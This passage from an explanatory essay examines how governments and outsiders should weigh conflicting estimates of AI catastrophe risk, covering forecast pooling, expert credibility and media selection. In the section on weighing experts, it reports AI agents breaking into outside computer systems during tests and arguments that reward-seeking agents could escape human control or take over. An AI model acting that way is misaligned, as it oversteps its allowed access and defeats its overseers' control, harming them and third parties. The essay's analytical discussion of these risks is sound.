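Whether that extra detail matters depends on the decision. For example, one risk might be definitely 2%, while another has a one-in-ten chance of being 20% and is otherwise zero. The expected harm is the same, so a government that must decide today and cares only about expected harm should treat them alike. If it can wait, it has a much better reason to pay for research on the uncertain risk, because the research might reveal whether the true figure is 20% or zero.

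Forecasters can also give separate estimates for different rates of AI progress. The panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Separate estimates preserve information about one reason people disagree, and a government could use them to prepare rules that take effect only if progress is rapid. But they don't include the probability of rapid progress, and people who agree on the pace may still disagree about the danger.

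The condition also has to be relevant to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which are easy to mark but are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. A rule that took effect when AI passed such exams might come into force long before the danger, or after it.

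### When a decision needs no pooled estimate

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If the probability is p, the measure prevents 0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p units of harm on average, so it is worth its cost when p is above 1%. The measure prevents an average of 20 units of harm if the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right, but only 0.12 units if the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right, so the sceptics would reject it.

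If the same measure costs 0.1 units, it is worth adopting at any probability above 0.1%. Both groups then favour it, so there is no need to combine their estimates. The table shows which estimates would justify the measure at other costs. The linear and logarithmic pools give the groups equal weight.

| Cost in units | Sceptics (0.12%) | Logarithmic pool (1.7%) | Linear pool (10.06%) | Concerned (20%) |
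|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 25 | No | No | No | No |

A government can skip pooling if the measure costs less than 0.12 units or more than 20, because the groups then agree on whether to adopt it. At costs in between, it has to decide how much to trust each group, though sometimes a rough judgment is enough. At a cost of 1 unit, for example, the measure is worth adopting under the linear pool once the concerned group has 4.4% of the weight, and under the logarithmic pool once it has 40%. A government that gives the concerned group at least 40% can therefore adopt the measure without choosing a formula.

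Comparing the worst possible mistakes does not avoid the choice of weights, because it leads to the same decision as the equal-weight linear pool. At a cost of 1 unit, adopting the measure wastes 0.88 units if the sceptics are right, and rejecting it loses 19 units if the concerned group is right, so adopting it looks safer. This rule favours the measure whenever it costs less than 10.06 units, halfway between 0.12 and 20, which is also the cutoff under the equal-weight pool.

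Agreement at a cost of 0.1 units is also fragile. The sceptics expect a net gain of only 0.02 units, and they would have opposed the measure if their estimate had been 0.09%. They might also prefer to spend the money elsewhere, since they expect a return of only 1.2 units for every unit spent.

Both groups must also agree on the other figures. If the measure backfired and raised the risk by a tenth, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions might, a higher probability of catastrophe would be a stronger reason to reject it. The groups could also disagree about the size of the harm. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put it at a million units, which would justify the 1-unit measure at any probability above 0.001%. Both groups would then favour the measure, but because of a judgment about the value of future lives rather than their estimates of the risk. Narayanan and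 Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning can make extinction everyone's top priority however unlikely it is.

Benefits unrelated to AI catastrophe are a sounder basis for agreement. If the measure that costs 1 unit also does 0.95 units of other good, its net cost is 0.05 units, and it is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05%. If the other good reaches 1 unit, the measure breaks even at zero risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives examples that might qualify, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against dangerous pathogens whether or not AI was used to make them. A paper from RAND, a policy research organisation, describes resilience as a hedge for countries and companies too, because those that manage AI's risks well could eventually overtake those that developed the technology first.

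Measures like these may still leave most of the danger if the concerned group is right. Suppose a much stricter policy would halve the risk at a cost of 30 units. The policy would be worth 100 units by the concerned group's estimate, 0.6 by the sceptics', about 50 by the linear pool and 8.5 by the logarithmic pool. A government considering it has to decide how much to trust each group and how to combine their estimates.

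## How an outsider should weigh statements by famous people and specialists

Most people hear about AI risk from individuals, often because one of them has said something alarming, and never see a group's median estimate. On September 8, 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

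Coxon gave no probability. Less than two hours later, Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). He is concerned about future systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

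The next day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano estimated a 4% risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" within a year and 15% within three years. He added that the numbers are a rough indication of how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise estimates.

Reporters soon conflated these statements. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counted Christiano among the pioneers, although Christiano's figures were for losing control and his statement didn't mention Coxon or Hubinger. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and treated "within the next decade" as equivalent to "by the end of the decade". Shendruk also moved the date to 2030, while arguing that the number was meaningless.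 The date matters because a steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

### Who predicted what

*“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hinton told the BBC on September 9 that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate. The same site's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) covers his later dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The table adds Dario Amodei's estimate from 2025.

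| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | September 8, 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None ("could") |
| Hubinger | September 8, 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Christiano | September 9, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year / 3 years | 4% / 15% |
| Christiano | November 16, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
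| Hinton | September 9, 2026 | Human extinction | 10 years | 10% is reasonable |
| Hinton | October 2026 | Human extinction | Next few decades | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| LeCun | October 1, 2026 | Human extinction | None given | None ("zero concerns") |
| Huang | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | None (calls Hinton's figure unscientific) |

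Only Hubinger, Christiano and Hinton gave an outcome, a period and a number. The sceptics gave no numbers, so anyone who averages published estimates leaves them out. The forum user bardoonii, who collected estimates from AI safety podcasts, acknowledged this problem. LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng rarely appear on those shows, and when they do, they dispute the premise.

Christiano's estimate of 4% probably rose over the next two months, since he mentioned new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. It is unclear whether it more than doubled, as it seems to have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". An estimate of 4% already fits that description, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a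 half times 4%.

Christiano gave two larger numbers in the same interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. A careless reader could quote 10%, 33% or 50% as his estimate.

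Hinton has attached similar numbers to very different periods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) reports that he once suggested telling governments there was a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years. In September 2026 he accepted 10% for ten years, and in October he gave 10% to 20% for the next few decades. These figures can be consistent if he thinks the danger will come soon or not at all. But he has also explained that he uses his number to convey seriousness, not to make a prediction. He compared it to being told that a car had a 10% chance of overturning, in which case you wouldn't get in.

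Outsiders would therefore be unwise to read much into the difference between Hinton's 10% and someone else's 5%. Hinton also told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 1% would be silly. The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a chance of only about 0.8% over the same ten years, even for the death of a tenth of humanity. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Hinton can rule out the median expert's view.

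### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them.

A novice can't check most of an argument's technical premises, but can see whether each side answers the other. Christiano argues that AI may soon automate AI research, and that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. He also argues that companies train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could motivate them to escape human control. As evidence, he cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. LeCun blames those incidents on leaky test environments, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s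 completely deluded’*.

An outsider can compare LeCun's explanation with what the companies reported. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Anthropic first described three break-ins by its models as mainly operational failures, because it had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. LeCun's answer is incomplete because a leaky environment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they then attacked other systems. But a break-in is very far from human extinction, and a security researcher Hall interviewed sees the incidents as ordinary security failures that better practices could reduce.

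Agreement among experts is hard to interpret because some may be repeating what others believe. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once we know what the guru thinks, a thousand followers add no evidence. Several employees confirmed Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Employees are well placed to report what people around them think, but their reports don't show whether those people are right.

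Credentials are the easiest thing to check, but they don't settle whom to believe about extinction. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, yet the two reach opposite conclusions. Huang was right to say that Hinton's number doesn't become scientific because a scientist gave it, but running a chip company doesn't make someone an authority on extinction either.

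A prize for building AI is good evidence that someone understands how neural networks learn. That understanding helps them judge what future systems might be able to do, but it helps much less with judging whether governments will react in time, whether companies will cooperate, or whether a disaster that has started will kill everyone. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) gives Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's experience in AI safety. That is a better reason than a prize, since the work concerned the danger itself, but it doesn't make him an expert on politics.

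Outsiders can also separate what specialists know directly from what they predict. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, so his statement that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is strong evidence. His figure of 10% also depends on what other companies discover and what governments do, and his job gives him no special knowledge of either.

**Interests** are fairly easy to find out, but they could bias people in different directions, as they can with whole groups. LeCun runs a rival AI company, AMI Labs. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. Hubinger works for a company that was about to sell its shares to the public, and Christiano sits on a safety committee that matters more if the danger is great. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't make his estimate accurate.

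Track records would be the best test if these people had made many forecasts with clear deadlines. Huang claims that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong. Hinton's best-known mistake dates from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. LeCun underestimated AI in 2022, when he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. One famous mistake each is far too little evidence to score their forecasting.

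Christiano's one-year estimates have a deadline, but a year without a loss of control would barely test his 4% estimate of that risk. It would favour someone who had said 0.1% over him by a factor of only 1.04. The year would better test his superintelligence forecast. If nobody slows down and superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of it, that would favour someone who had given it a 1% chance over him by a factor of about 1.5.

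### How far one warning should move a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that the world is headed for an AI catastrophe, and then sees a researcher's warning. Some researchers worry too much, so there would be some warnings even in a safe world. The strength of the warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If it is 1.5 times as likely, Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by 1.5, from 2:98 to 3:98, or a probability of about 3%.

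The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration. It could apply if 15% of researchers would give a warning when the danger is real and 10% would when it isn't, assuming the reader hears from a researcher picked at random. Journalists don't usually pick at random. If a journalist keeps calling researchers until one gives a warning, the article may be almost as likely to appear when the danger isn't real as when it is.

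| Researchers the journalist is willing to call | Chance of a warning, dangerous world | Chance of a warning, safe world | Ratio | A 2% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% | 1.23 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 2.0% |

The same calculation applies to a journalist who looks for someone to say that everything is fine.

Selection of this kind was easy to see in September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine people who were sounding the alarm, as its headline said. Scribner included a safety researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Readers were selective too. By September 10, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views, according to Zeteo, while a reply by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, had 506,000. Hubinger is more senior and posted first,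 so the percentage alone doesn't explain the eightyfold difference, but a reader was far more likely to see Hubinger's percentage than Wolfe's reply.

A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker has something to lose by giving it. Suppose that 3% of researchers would give such a warning in a dangerous world, and 1% in a safe one. These warnings are rare, but they are three times as likely in the dangerous world, so hearing one raises a 2% belief that the world is dangerous to almost 6%. Hall wrote that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post, and Coxon gave up his job. Christiano criticised the industry while joining the board of one of its largest companies, and later said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

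It is less clear how much Hubinger risked by posting. His chief executive had already given a 25% chance of things going very badly, so Hubinger was hardly defying the company. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying this is much easier than doing it, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company sold its shares.

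A real sacrifice mainly shows that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. It also matters whether the speaker has evidence that outsiders lack. Testimony from an employee who had seen an unreleased model try to take over a data centre would justify a much larger change in an outsider's estimate. Coxon told CNN that he was afraid of AI making itself more intelligent, not of what current models can do, and Christiano's argument rests mostly on public evidence. Readers who already knew that many people at Anthropic were worried therefore had little reason to change their estimate in September.

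### Counting the same opinion twice

An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own reasoning alone. Most people then adjust it to reach an "all-things-considered" estimate, because others who disagree may know something they don't. Hinton has given both kinds of figure. In a 2024 Q&A, he said he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". He said he doesn't usually give this number because other people think the risk is lower, and that taking into account the views of everyone he knows brings him to 10% to 20%. Christiano also calls his 4% and 15% "all-things-considered" estimates.

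An estimate adjusted for other people's opinions is a sensible guide for the person who makes it, but it distorts the result when an outsider averages it with theirs. Suppose Ada's own reasoning gives 50%, while Bela and Chen each reach 1%. If Ada weights all three opinions equally and publicly states their average, 17.3%, an outsider who averages the three public figures gets 6.4%. Bela's and Chen's opinions count twice, once directly and once through Ada, so Ada's own reasoning gets a ninth of the weight instead of a third.

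Double counting can also make a risk look larger. Someone who treated Zeteo's nine warnings as independent, and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each, would multiply them by 38 in total and go from 2% to 44%. But several of the nine were replying to Coxon or Hubinger, and many had worked at the same few companies. If they all rely on the same arguments, the nine together may justify little more of an update than one would.

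Anyone who collects estimates should therefore ask each person for both an independent impression and a figure adjusted for other people's views, then combine the independent impressions and adjust only at the end. For Hinton, that means using his figure above 50%, not the 10% to 20% that newspapers usually print. Publications rarely specify which kind of figure they are reporting. Hinton's higher figure is also more than two years old, and his view may have changed.

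### Joint statements

A joint statement seems to keep journalists from choosing extreme speakers, because hundreds of people agree to the same words. In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues identify as the three most cited living AI scientists, but LeCun did not sign.

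The signatures are good evidence that serious AI researchers worry about extinction, but we can't infer much from them about how likely those researchers think it is. Someone could sign whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 90%.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is about tools for controlling the pace of AI development, and its signatories had different reasons for supporting it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned the liberties of the free world. A signature shows only that the person accepts the shared text, so it is not evidence that all 1,171 original signatories share Gao's fears.

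The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees received the statement. If 5,000 did, 1,171 signatures would be 23% of them. If 50,000 did, they would be about 2%. The remaining employees may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one phrase or never opened the email. In a survey with a 15% response rate, we at least know how many people didn't answer. Maxwell reports that the list later passed 1,300 names, but the organisers may have reached more people, so the increase doesn't show that opinion changed.

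Many of them probably also risked little by signing. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so an employee who signed was often agreeing with a boss. The leaders' signatures may be more informative, because the tools they asked for could slow their companies down, though any limits might apply to their competitors too.

Many of the same people appear repeatedly in news coverage of AI risk. For example, Hinton's 2023 signature, his BBC interview and his dispute with Huang are three news stories about one person's opinion.

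### Splitting the difference or trusting your own judgment

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do when an epistemic peer, an equally capable and well-informed person, reaches a different conclusion. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), argues for giving a peer's view the same weight as your own. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), gives the example of two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $43 and the other $45. If both have been equally reliable, each should become much less confident and think the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own.

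Thomas Kelly objected to this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%, and one forecaster correctly arrives at that figure while a peer makes a mistake and arrives at 19%. Splitting the difference would move both to 10%, regardless of who had reasoned well. In later work Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but maintains that the original evidence still counts, so the forecaster who made the mistake should move further.

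Christensen answers that both forecasters feel sure they have reasoned correctly. If each may use the disputed reasoning to judge the other, anyone can dismiss a critic simply for disagreeing. He therefore thinks people should judge each other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute, such as past accuracy.

In arguments about AI, it is difficult to judge people's reliability independently of the dispute. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so they have little reason to regard each other as peers. Concerned and sceptical forecasters likewise disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy, what goals it will have and which historical precedents matter. Once they set those disagreements aside, they have few grounds for judging each other. One is accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions, where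 the two groups did about equally well.

Unlike either forecaster, someone who can't assess the arguments has to judge the experts rather than their arguments. Kelly's advice to rely on the evidence is of little use to a person who can't tell what the evidence supports, and feeling that extinction sounds like science fiction doesn't count as assessing the evidence. If Goldman's tests don't favour either side, the natural choice is to give both equal weight.

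If a viewer gives equal weight to each guest on a news programme, the producer who chose the guests determines the result. If the guests are Hubinger and LeCun, and the viewer treats their positions as 10% and zero, the average is 5%. If Yampolskiy replaces Hubinger, the average is 50%. It is better to start with a survey whose participants weren't chosen for their opinions, and then adjust the estimate modestly for each individual statement.

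A reader who studies the arguments can rely more on their own judgment, as Kelly recommends. But the two sides of the adversarial collaboration still disagreed after long study. A newcomer who becomes sure that one side is right should remember that equally careful people have studied the same arguments and become sure of the opposite.
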